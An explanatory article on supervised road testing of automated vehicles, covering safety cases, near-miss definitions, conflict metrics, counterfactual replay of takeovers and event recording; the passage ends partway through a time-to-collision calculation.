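# Handling near misses and supervisor lapses in autonomous vehicle field testing

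## How supervised road testing is meant to stay safe

In supervised road testing, an unfinished automated vehicle drives on public roads while a trained person on board watches it and takes over when it errs. This stage comes after testing in simulators and on closed tracks, and before driving with an empty driver's seat. California builds this order into its permits. According to Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a company there first tests with a safety driver supervising constantly from inside the vehicle, then with remote supervision only, and then opens a commercial service.

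A test vehicle is usually a production car or van with added cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and computers. The sensors, computers and software make up the automated driving system (ADS), which detects other road users, plans a path, steers and brakes. A developer designs the ADS for an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should be able to drive. An early domain might be mapped city streets in dry daylight at up to 30 mph. The person on board drives when the vehicle is outside this domain.

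The supervisor goes by several names. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), guidance from the body that coordinates Britain's test sites, uses "safety driver" only for someone inside the vehicle with normal driving controls. "Safety operator" is a wider term that also covers remote staff and people on board who have only an emergency stop button.

An autonomy failure occurs when the automated driving system (ADS) does something unsafe or fails to do something safety requires, whether or not harm results. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, which either the supervisor or the ADS can start.

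### What the supervisor does on a shift

*Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020), the first edition of Britain's specification for such trials, calls for checks before and during each test, which might cover traffic flow, weather and how other people are using the road. Once the ADS is driving, the supervisor watches the road as a driver would, checks that the vehicle is doing what it should, and brakes, steers or switches the system off if it isn't. Some takeovers are routine, because a route can include agreed zones where the supervisor always drives. After the test, there may be a debrief and a form for reporting anything that went wrong.

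Many programmes have put two people in the vehicle. Templeton (2018), in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, traces the practice to Google and to the teams in the US military's DARPA robot-driving contests. One person sits behind the wheel and watches the road continuously. The other mostly monitors the software but looks up often, and can cover for a few seconds while the first shifts in the seat or rests their eyes. Templeton thinks company also makes the job less dull, so a pair should miss fewer failures than one person. He offers no measurements of this but urges companies to make them.

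### Why developers test in traffic at all

Developers expect these vehicles to fail, and they test them on the road partly to find out how. *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, from the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, describes the usual cycle. Human-driven vehicles collect sensor data in real traffic, engineers run the data through simulators many times to amplify the difficult situations, and the revised software goes back on public roads for validation.

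Templeton explains why the last step is hard to drop. Engineers can feed the ADS a recording of a human's drive and see what it would have done, but once the ADS would have acted differently, for example by braking where the human did not, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. A simulator can model what follows, but in 2018 Templeton judged that simulating radar and lidar faithfully was close to impossible. He added that nobody would trust a vehicle in service without a good record on real roads. Michael DeKort, replying beneath the essay, held that proper simulation should do at least 99.99% of the work, following the example of aerospace, and that staging dangerous situations in traffic would cost lives. They disagree largely about how faithful simulators can be. Companies have tended to use all of these methods. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety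 Driver*, reports that the developer Nuro combined large-scale simulation and closed-course trials with about a year of supervised driving before it ran vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat.

Templeton accepts that supervised road testing puts the public at risk, and compares it with letting a learner drive beside an instructor. Testing has the advantage that a lesson from one vehicle passes to the whole fleet. But he acknowledges that a developer has billions to spend, while a learner's family has very little, so the developer can afford a safer method if one exists. His standard is that the vehicle and its supervisor together should endanger other people no more than an ordinary driver delivering pizza.

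### From autonomy failure to crash

In supervised testing, a crash normally happens only if the ADS mishandles a traffic situation and the supervisor then fails to notice, decide what to do and act in time. If the supervisor intervenes early enough, the event is a routine disengagement. A late intervention may result in a near miss, an event without a collision in which a small change in timing, position or response would have caused one. If the supervisor does not intervene at all, the outcome depends on whether anyone is in the vehicle's path.

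Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the vehicle and the supervisor as one system. Its total failure rate includes the rate of autonomy failures multiplied by the share of them that the supervisor fails to handle. If the ADS fails once every *d* miles and the supervisor fails to handle a fraction *p* of those failures, unhandled failures occur *p/d* times per mile.

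Templeton estimates that human drivers have about one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles. Uber's test cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles, while Google's programme, later Waymo, once reported needing it every 80,000 miles. If we pessimistically assume that every missed rescue ends in a reportable accident, Uber's supervisors could miss no more than one rescue in about 38,000 to match the human rate, while Waymo's could miss one in six. This calculation overstates the better system's safety because it treats the supervisor's miss rate as fixed, and people tend to pay less attention as failures become rarer. It also assumes that the car's errors and the supervisor's are unrelated. Templeton thinks they may even offset each other, since supervisors concentrate harder in complicated traffic, but low sun can dazzle a camera and a person at the same time.

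Other road users enter this chain at more than one point:

- **At the start**, a cyclist who swerves or a driver who runs a red light creates the situation that the ADS has to handle.
- **During the failure**, another driver may brake or steer away and so prevent a collision that neither the ADS nor the supervisor would have avoided.
- **At the end**, their position decides whether a vehicle in the wrong place hits anybody.

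Other road users can also cause a crash without any autonomy failure, by running into a test vehicle that has stopped properly. Chen and Shladover cite an analysis by Wang and colleagues of crashes on public roads between 2014 and 2018, over 3.7 million miles of testing, which attributed 94% of the crashes to other parties. That share should be treated with caution because the companies themselves file California's crash reports, and a driver who hits a test car from behind may be legally at fault even when the car braked for no good reason.

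Chen and Shladover compared supervised test driving in San Francisco up to November 2022 with Uber's human-driven trips there in 2020, and found almost the same number of crashes per million miles. They counted a crash against the ADS even if the supervisor had switched it off just beforehand. They warned that the samples were too small to show whether automated systems were safer or less safe than people. Similar crash rates are roughly what Templeton's standard requires, but the rate for test driving covers the car and supervisor together, so it doesn't show how often the ADS would crash on its own.

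### The safety case and its three claims

Crashes are rare, so a company cannot wait for crash statistics to learn whether its testing is safe. It has to justify the testing in advance, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, say that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600, a safety standard for such products, was published in 2020. The argument starts from a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until each is small enough to test. In a small example from Koopman (2021), separate evidence supports each of the claims that a vehicle detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. This structure is useful because a critic can point to the exact claim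 that lacks support.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, outlined a safety case for road testing in *Ensuring The Safety of On-Road Self-Driving Car Testing* in April 2018, weeks after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. He asked developers to show that the safety driver pays adequate attention and has time to react, and that disengagement works when things go wrong. A year later, Koopman and Osyk proposed three broader claims: the supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, the supervisor must manage the failure adequately, and the type and frequency of failures must be compatible with effective human supervision.

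A small tree under those claims might look like this for an imaginary delivery van on 30 mph streets. The lower branches are illustrative and do not come from Koopman and Osyk.

**Top claim:** testing this software release on these streets adds no more risk for other people than an ordinary van with a competent driver.

- **The supervisor is alert and responds in time.**
  - Supervisors watch the road for the whole shift. *Evidence:* gaze-camera records from shifts of the planned length.
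  - They act soon enough. *Evidence:* response times on a closed track, where trainers trigger faults without warning.
- **The supervisor handles the failure correctly.**
  - Supervisors choose a safe action, such as braking instead of swerving into the next lane. *Evidence:* scored drills.
  - The van obeys them. *Evidence:* tests of the brake, steering and cut-off switch while the ADS is malfunctioning.
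- **People can supervise failures of this kind.**
  - Failures become visible early enough. *Evidence:* recorded failures, set against the measured response times.
  - Their frequency suits the supervision. *Evidence:* failure counts for this release, alongside attention records from the same shifts.

The third claim is the least obvious, but some arithmetic shows why it is needed. At 30 mph the van covers 13.4 metres a second. If the ADS normally brakes gently for a pedestrian, at 3 metres per second squared, it starts about 30 metres away. A supervisor who trusts it to brake notices a failure only after the van has passed that point without braking. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to recognise this and press the pedal, the van travels 20 of the 30 metres, and even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared leaves it moving at about 10 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. With a response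 time of one second, it would stop about five metres short. The slower supervisor was attentive and did the right thing, but the failure became apparent too late. The remedy is therefore to change the test procedure more than to correct the supervisor, for example by instructing supervisors to brake earlier or by displaying the ADS's planned actions.

### What PAS 1881 requires

Britain has a published specification for such safety cases, PAS 1881, from the British Standards Institution (BSI). Fowler was technical author of the 2020 edition, which BSI revised in *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles* (2022). BSI published the current edition, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), on 16 March 2026. This edition applies where a person inside the vehicle continuously monitors it and its surroundings and can intervene at once. The company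 running the trial must show that the trial presents no unreasonable risk. It must also show that it has reduced the risks to everyone affected as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

BSI added several requirements in 2026. Companies must assess their routes to inform the risk assessment. They must also show that the controls for overriding the ADS are robust enough to count as a safety measure in both emergencies and precautionary takeovers. Further requirements cover the review and approval of safety cases and the safety management system that supports them (the company's formal arrangements for policy, risk control and assurance). The new edition also contains a method for deciding which incidents and near misses need a response first.

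The 2020 wording is more specific about the supervisor and matches much of Koopman and Osyk's argument. Fowler required a company using a safety driver to explain how it manages complacency, distraction and fatigue, to give evidence that the driver has "sufficient time to effectively diagnose and safely respond to anomalies", and to describe how it monitors the driver's performance. These items don't directly address how often the ADS fails, but the safety case must also describe how the company monitors the ADS's behaviour and the supervisor's interventions, and how it captures and analyses disengagements that the system starts. Those records would show how often the ADS fails, but no clause explicitly requires the company to assess whether a supervisor can stay attentive at that rate. Fowler also required the risk assessment to include the company's assumptions about how other road users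 behave, and the safety case to say how the company monitors its assumptions during the trial. The safety case must also set abort criteria, which define the level or type of incident that halts further trials until a safety review is complete.

The closest American counterpart is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), usually cited as J3018, which covers how to train in-vehicle supervisors and conduct road tests. Koopman (2024) argues in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* that every company testing on public roads should conform to J3018. He recalls that in the early years, testers commonly claimed to be safe simply because they had a safety driver.

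### Where testing stands in 2026

Several prominent American programmes now do at least part of their driving without a supervisor in the vehicle. Nuro supplies the ADS for robotaxis that Lucid builds and Uber will operate. It began testing them in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, always with a person in the driver's seat. In November 2026 the companies started tests without one in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. According to Faisal, Nuro is one of only six companies with permission to test this way in California. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, reports that the cars are almost ready to carry the public. The companies plan to open the service in early 2027.

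Tesla has also moved toward driving without supervision. In August 2026 its fleet in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running unsupervised, Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Two weeks later the company announced a total of one million unsupervised miles. Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026) describes this as a sharp rise in six weeks. Waymo is about 200 million unsupervised miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Newcomers still start with an in-vehicle supervisor under California's staged permits, and BSI wrote its 2026 edition for trials that have one.

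People remain involved even when the driver's seat is empty. California's second stage requires remote supervision, and companies in commercial service employ remote assistants, who respond to queries from vehicles in situations the vehicles cannot resolve. Koopman (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a robotaxi encountered a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs showing. The robotaxi sent a query to an assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the bus, as three human drivers had done.

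## What counts as a near miss

An event counts as a near miss if a small change would have turned it into a collision, whoever was at fault and whether or not the supervisor took over.

Traffic researchers mostly use a narrower term, the near-crash. It comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers make their usual trips in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) summarises the definition that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute uses. There must be no contact, and the manoeuvre that caused the conflict must be unplanned. At least one party must have needed to brake, steer or accelerate quickly to avoid a crash, often with two seconds or less between the start of the reaction and the potential impact. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo,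 Klauer and colleagues, 2010), a study for the American road safety agency NHTSA, uses a stricter definition, in which the evasive manoeuvre had to approach the limits of what the vehicle could do.

Both definitions depend on somebody taking evasive action. This makes near-crashes easier to find, because software can search months of recordings for hard braking and sharp steering. The definitions work less well for a test fleet, where the ADS may not detect a pedestrian while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. If the vehicle then passes half a metre from the pedestrian, nobody has taken evasive action, but the people running the programme would still want to know about it. The wider definition includes this event.

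### How near misses differ from similar events

An autonomy failure and a near miss can each happen without the other. A vehicle that drifts into an oncoming lane has failed, but if the lane is empty, there is no near miss. When a driver cuts in and the vehicle correctly brakes hard, the event is a near miss even though the autonomy did not fail.

Disengagements are a poor guide to danger, as Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*. In September 2025 they ran a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software over 236 km of city streets, rural roads and motorway, with a safety driver on board. They recorded 30 disengagements, and an annotator used the logs to sort them into five categories:

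- a critical safety failure, where an accident was highly probable without the takeover
- a precautionary takeover, where the ADS was misbehaving but would probably have recovered
- a regulatory violation, where the takeover only prevented an offence and nobody was in immediate danger
- an operational deadlock, where the van stopped safely but could not work out how to continue
- a false positive, where the ADS was driving safely and legally and did not need help.

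Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. Three followed a misreading of a red light, and about eight freed a van that had got stuck, usually behind parked vehicles. The other 13 or so might have been related to a collision. In one of these, the ADS lost track of a bus ahead and started to accelerate towards it. In two others, the software lost its connection to the vehicle during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. A company that reported only the total would not distinguish these events from takeovers to free a van stuck behind parked vehicles.

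A near miss can occur without a traffic violation, and a violation may endanger nobody. Any contact, however minor, is a collision and not a near miss. McClafferty and Walker's crash category includes any contact at any speed, and its lowest level covers a tyre that clips a kerb on a tight turn. A scraped kerb therefore ranks as a crash, while a car that misses a child by 20 cm at 40 mph does not. A programme that ranks events by outcome alone will put some of them in the wrong order.

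### Four hard cases

| Event | Autonomy failure? | Disengagement? | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor takes over, and the logs later show that the ADS was coping | No | Yes | No, unless the takeover caused a close call |
| The ADS runs a red light with nobody near the junction | Yes | No | No |
| A cyclist swerves and so avoids a test vehicle that has not yielded | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
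| The ADS drifts over the centre line and back, unnoticed, a second before an oncoming car passes | Yes | No | Yes |

Five of the six unnecessary takeovers, or false positives, that Seegert and colleagues found happened as the van approached an object it had already detected. The sixth was at a traffic-light stop line. They attribute these takeovers to a lack of trust and suggest showing the safety driver how confident the system is. But the annotator could judge each takeover from the logs, while the supervisor had to decide before knowing the outcome. A needless takeover usually does little harm, and a supervisor who waits to be sure may act too late. A programme that treats these takeovers as mistakes risks teaching its supervisors to wait.

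It is also hard to be sure that a takeover was unnecessary. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of drivers using assistance systems, cautions that its records cannot establish how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on. Finding out requires a simulation, which relies on its own assumptions.

When a test vehicle runs a red light on an empty road, the difficulty is deciding how "small" a change must be for the event to count as a near miss. There might have been a crash if a crossing car had arrived a minute earlier, but that reasoning would make almost every violation a near miss. A programme needs a limit. For example, it could count an event as a near miss only if moving someone who was actually present by two seconds or less would have led to a collision. If nobody was in range, the event is only an autonomy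 failure and a violation.

A takeover at an empty junction can still be more serious than many near misses, because its cause may have nothing to do with whether the junction is empty. The van in Seegert and colleagues' test passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. On a route with 13 lights, that still means about one light-related takeover every six trips, and whether the junction has traffic in it each time is a matter of chance.

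Both near-crash definitions include cases where the other party swerves, since the evasive action can come from any vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. A programme that reviews only its disengagements may miss these cases, because the ADS can keep driving normally and the supervisor may have had no time to act. The test vehicle's braking record may also look smooth.

The unnoticed failure falls outside the near-crash definitions because nobody reacted. It matters more to the safety of supervised testing than the unnecessary takeover does, because it shows that the ADS failed and the supervisor did not catch it. In Koopman and Osyk's terms, it counts toward the share of failures that supervisors miss, which is the most important number for a safety case and the hardest to observe. If the oncoming lane had been empty for a kilometre, the event would not have been a near miss, but the failure and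 the supervisor lapse would have been the same.

### Measuring how close it was

Engineers use a few simple measures to find and rank conflicts. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) gives the usual definitions of two of them. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if their movements stay unchanged. For a vehicle at speed *v*₁ following another at speed *v*₂, with a gap *d* between them:

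TTC = *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies when two paths cross. If one road user leaves the crossing zone at time *t*₁ and the other arrives there at *t*₂:

PET = *t*₂ − *t*₁

Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just stop a vehicle before it reached a stationary object. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), and setting that distance equal to the gap gives:

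*a* = *v*² / (2*d*)

Suppose a test vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and a stopped object is 40 m ahead. Time to collision is 40/20 = 2 seconds, and required deceleration is 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s². That is firm braking but well within what a car can do on a dry road. Post-encroachment time (PET) is undefined here because the object never leaves the vehicle's path.

TTC does not show how hard a collision will be to avoid. At 10 m/s with 20 m to go, TTC is again 2 seconds, but the required braking is only 2.5 m/s². It also gives no warning when two vehicles travel at the same speed a few metres apart, since the closing speed is zero. And it can flag ordinary driving. A car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² and stops one metre behind a queue has a TTC of about 0.8 seconds shortly before it stops. Seegert and colleagues note that studies typically set the near-miss threshold for TTC and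 PET at one second, so that stop would count as a near miss.

PET has the advantage of measuring something that actually happened, but it can be calculated only if both parties pass through the same place. If the cyclist in the third case swerved away before the paths crossed, there is no PET. It also doesn't reflect speed or effort. A one-second gap is normal between two walkers, but it may also be the result of an emergency stop.

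Required deceleration leaves out the time it takes to respond. In the 20 m/s example, a supervisor who needs one second to react has only 20 m left to stop, and the required braking doubles to 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage. A car that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so braking must begin within 0.75 seconds. On a wet road where the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s², braking must begin at once. The formula also omits steering and any vehicle following closely.

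Two programmes with identical vehicles could report very different numbers of near misses if they used different thresholds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses the label "near-crash" only when a generalised form of time-to-collision (TTC) falls to half a second or less.

Human reviewers can correct some of this. McClafferty and Walker developed a four-level severity scale for near-crashes, based on relative speed, time to collision and type of conflict, with room for the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers can rate a conflict as more severe when the other party is more vulnerable. They note that drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to, so how hard a driver reacts is a poor guide to the danger. Raters agreed more often when they had reference materials and training. For test fleets, Seegert and colleagues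 also favour combining measurements with judgement, because no single number can be used to rank a deadlock against a missed pedestrian.

### Replaying an event without the takeover

When a supervisor takes over, nobody sees what the ADS would have done next. Counterfactual simulation tries to fill that gap. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe Waymo's procedure in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. It runs roughly as follows:

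1. Engineers load the vehicle's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with its sensor recordings.
2. They run the driving software from that point for a few seconds, and the simulator calculates how the vehicle would have moved.
3. They compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If no positions overlap, they count no collision.
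4. If positions do overlap, they replace the other party's recorded movement with a modelled reaction. The model sets how soon a driver, cyclist or pedestrian responds to the surprise, and how hard they brake or swerve.
5. They check again for contact. If there is any, they estimate its severity from what was hit, the impact speed and the angle.

Engineers model other people's reactions because a recording shows how those people responded to the supervisor, and they might have responded differently to the ADS. In Schwall and colleagues' example, the ADS starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The supervisor takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If the engineers replay that driver's recorded movement behind a slowing ADS, the two cars collide in the simulation, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

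Whether a takeover prevented a collision, and how severe a one, can depend on how quickly the other driver would have reacted. In a hypothetical case, the ADS would have stopped across a junction with a car 40 m away approaching at 20 m/s, whose driver can brake at 8 m/s². If the driver responds within 0.75 seconds, there is no collision. A response after one second leads to an impact at about 20 mph, and a response after 1.5 seconds leads to one at about 35 mph. All three are plausible human response times, so the engineers' choice of response-time model determines whether they classify the takeover as harmless or as having prevented a serious crash.

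Replay can also undercount near misses. If a cyclist swerved to safety, the recorded path includes the swerve, so the simulation shows no overlap between the cyclist and the vehicle. The engineers then do not go on to ask whether another cyclist would have swerved in time.

### Waymo's 2020 results

Waymo applied the method to all its 2019 driving with supervisors in its service area around Phoenix, Arizona, which came to 6.1 million miles. It added 65,000 miles without a supervisor from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The company reported every contact, however slight, and every takeover that ended in contact when simulated. There were 47 such events, 18 actual and 29 simulated:

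| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| Some chance of injury, airbag deployment in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 29 simulated events were real contacts that would have been worse had the supervisor not intervened, which brings the number of real contacts to 20. One of the 20 happened without a supervisor, so the supervised cars had 19, or about three per million miles. According to the simulations, they would have had 46, or about seven and a half per million miles, if the supervisors had never taken over. On these figures, the supervisors prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

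Schwall and colleagues attribute all eight of the most severe events at least partly to another road user's error or offence. In one, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle at night on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the ADS stopped completely and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the oncoming driver would not have reacted at all, because the driving suggested impairment or fatigue. If the driver had been alert enough to swerve, the event would have been a near miss.

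In four simulated contacts, the ADS slowed for a right turn, a car tried to pass it on the right, and the supervisor took over. Engineers can learn more from this pattern than from the number it adds to the total, because it points to one situation that the vehicle could handle better, for example by positioning itself so that drivers aren't tempted to pass on the right.

Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes. They also say that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. More than 99.9% of disengagements fell into this no-contact group, so even a small error rate there could matter. Waymo used its own behaviour models, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

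*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo compared the estimated collision rates with human benchmarks when deciding whether a system was ready, and used closed-course tests to check assumptions in the simulator.

### Newer uses of the method

Schwall and colleagues suggested replacing the single modelled reaction with a range of possible ones. Nuro has since done this in *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025). The paper first identifies which party did something surprising and which had to respond. It then simulates the response many times, with different reaction times and braking, and weights each outcome by its probability. In one example, a driver meeting a cyclist has a 20% chance of a collision that causes injury, a 30% chance of one that only damages property and a 50% chance of avoiding contact. The paper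 counts this as half a collision and adds up such fractions over all the miles driven.

Roy-Singh and colleagues checked the method on 82 reconstructed events from SHRP 2, a large American naturalistic driving study. Seventeen of these had ended in a collision, and the method estimated 17.15. The close match is partly luck, because the method estimated 12.6 collisions among the 17 real ones and 4.6 among the events that had ended safely. It also predicted more severe collisions than had occurred. On a second set, from dashboard cameras, it estimated about 79 collisions, but there had been 131. Roy-Singh and colleagues explain that this set contained far too many crashes compared with near misses. Their method estimates what a typical range of drivers would do, so it will underestimate collisions in a set of events chosen because the driver failed.

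Nuro then replayed 250,000 miles of sensor data from its test vehicles with a new software release. It found six conflicts with other vehicles in which the ADS had caused some risk of a collision. The expected total across the six was 0.4 collisions with injury and 1.7 with property damage. In one conflict, the ADS began a right turn into traffic and stopped for no reason after entering the lane. The model estimated that the approaching driver had a 91.5% chance of avoiding a collision. A method that returned only the most likely outcome would have recorded no collision and might have missed the event.

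In six other conflicts, a cyclist had to react to the ADS. The model seemed to overestimate the danger in these because the cyclist in the model could not steer around the vehicle. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept some exaggeration because they want to avoid overlooking faults.

*Collision avoidance effectiveness* (2026) also uses counterfactual simulation, but it starts from human crashes instead of takeovers. It puts an ADS in the place of the responding vehicle in reconstructions of fatal collisions from a ten-year period, and compares it with a model of a driver who is always attentive.

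### Do near misses predict crashes?

People have long hoped that near misses could predict serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked on industrial safety for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Road safety researchers draw a similar pyramid, with fatal crashes at the top and near misses and ordinary traffic below. If the proportions were fixed, a test programme could estimate its crashes by dividing its near misses by a constant. Critics of Heinrich's ratio doubt that such a constant exists. They also argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so preventing small mishaps may not prevent severe accidents.

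Guo and colleagues tested the idea for driving with data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which had recorded about 11 near-crashes for every crash. Each additional near-crash a driver had went with a 23% higher crash frequency, so a driver with five more than another would have nearly three times as many crashes. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes changed with traffic density, surface condition, and whether the road was straight or curved. They found no significant change with the driver's age or sex, lighting, or weather, though with only 68 crashes they could easily have missed one.

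*Crashes and crash-surrogate events* assumes that the ratio varies and estimates it from the context and details of each event. Its method predicted crash frequencies reasonably well, but the sample included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

Guo and colleagues judged near-crashes useful. Combining them with crashes made their estimates of how dangerous a factor was more precise but consistently too low. A factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is therefore probably at least as dangerous as it looks.

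More worryingly for supervised testing, Guo and colleagues also found that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues do not regard this as an obstacle, because they were studying risk factors such as drowsiness and did not count the driver's reaction as a risk factor. In a test vehicle, however, much of the risk depends on whether the supervisor reacts. A collection of near misses consists mostly of events in which somebody responded in time, so it will provide little information about events in which nobody does.

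*Behavior based predictive safety analytics pilot study* found that drivers' scores for traffic violations and sensation seeking correlated at around 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Some of the difference may be due to chance, which plays a large part in rare events. Still, it suggests that people who have close calls are easier to identify than people who will crash.

Extreme value methods try to estimate crashes from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio. Analysts take the closest encounter in each hour of driving, measured for example by TTC, and fit a statistical distribution to these extremes. They then extrapolate to the point where the time reaches zero, which is a collision. If *x* is the TTC with its sign reversed, so that larger values are more dangerous, the generalised extreme value distribution is:

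*G*(*x*) = exp{ −[1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*) }

Here *μ* sets the typical hourly extreme, *σ* sets how widely the extremes spread, and *ξ* sets how quickly more extreme values become rarer. The probability of a collision in an hour is 1 − *G*(0).

Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimated collision rate. When *ξ* approaches zero and the typical closest encounter has a TTC of 2 seconds, the formula gives one collision in about 150 hours if the spread is 0.4 seconds, but one in about 55 hours if it is 0.5 seconds. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies a model of this family along a whole road corridor and cites several earlier studies that used sensor data from automated vehicles.

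The extrapolation works only if near misses and crashes belong to the same continuum. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to check this in the 100-Car data, and found a severe discrepancy involving near-crashes in which the driver was about to hit the vehicle in front. According to the paper, the way researchers select near-crashes can introduce bias. Guo and colleagues also found the biggest difference in reactions in these rear-end conflicts.

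Two studies from 2026 support more limited uses of near misses. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2. It concludes that near-crashes are useful for modelling moderate- and high-severity events, but leaves better prediction of extreme crashes to future research.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes. In both California and Virginia, stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The estimated effect was more than ten times as large in Virginia as in California, which is further evidence against a universal ratio. The study shows where human drivers are likely to crash. A test programme could use that to choose its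 routes, but would learn little about how often its own vehicles would crash.

Ratios taken from human drivers may not fit automated fleets, because the fleets have a different mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports this difference, which is consistent with an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which collisions at intersections fell the most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues add in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that even crashes of the same type, such as being hit from behind, can happen in different ways. An ADS might also brake hard more often than a person but crash less, or drive smoothly past a pedestrian it has not detected.

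In a supervised fleet, the number of near misses depends partly on the supervisors. Cautious supervisors take over early, which produces many disengagements and few near misses. If the company replaced them with more relaxed supervisors, near misses would rise even if the software stayed the same.

Outside researchers can do little to test whether near misses predict crashes in automated fleets, because they would need records of both from the same vehicles, along with the miles driven. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, regard actual crashes on the road as the best measure of safety, but in December 2025 they found that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Near-miss records are even harder to get. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve employees of automated vehicle companies, who tended to see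 such records as a competitive advantage because they contain knowledge about how to make the vehicles safer.

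## How programmes record failures and near misses

A test vehicle produces more recordings than anyone could watch. To find the few seconds that show a failure or near miss, a programme relies mainly on supervisors to flag them, software to search for signs such as hard braking, and staff to review the results.

### One event, from the road to an engineer

In another example, the imaginary delivery van is on a street with a 30 mph limit. A pedestrian is crossing 30 metres ahead and the ADS fails to brake. The supervisor notices, presses the brake one second later, and the van stops about five metres short of the pedestrian.

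The van's sensor log contains the camera, radar and lidar data, the ADS's classification of each object, its planned path, and its commands to the brakes and steering. It also marks when the supervisor took control. A log can contain information that no witness could know. For example, Uber's ADS detected the pedestrian in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly, according to the federal accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

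The supervisor then tags the event. Uber's supervisors in 2018 did this on a tablet, which offered buttons such as "Critical" and "Autonomy" after a takeover. Judging by the labels, "Critical" described how serious the event was and "Autonomy" described what had caused it. The van's supervisor would want to record both. Tagging takes attention away from the road just after something has gone wrong. In a two-person crew, the second person can do it, but a supervisor working alone might do better to press one button and record a spoken note.

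Meanwhile, software searches the log for automatic triggers. The van braked at about 8 metres per second squared, which would set off any reasonable hard-braking trigger. A trigger based on time to collision (TTC) might miss the event. If the pedestrian stands still and the van is going to stop 5.4 metres short, its distance from her at speed *v* is 5.4 + *v*²/16, so:

TTC = 5.4/*v* + *v*/16

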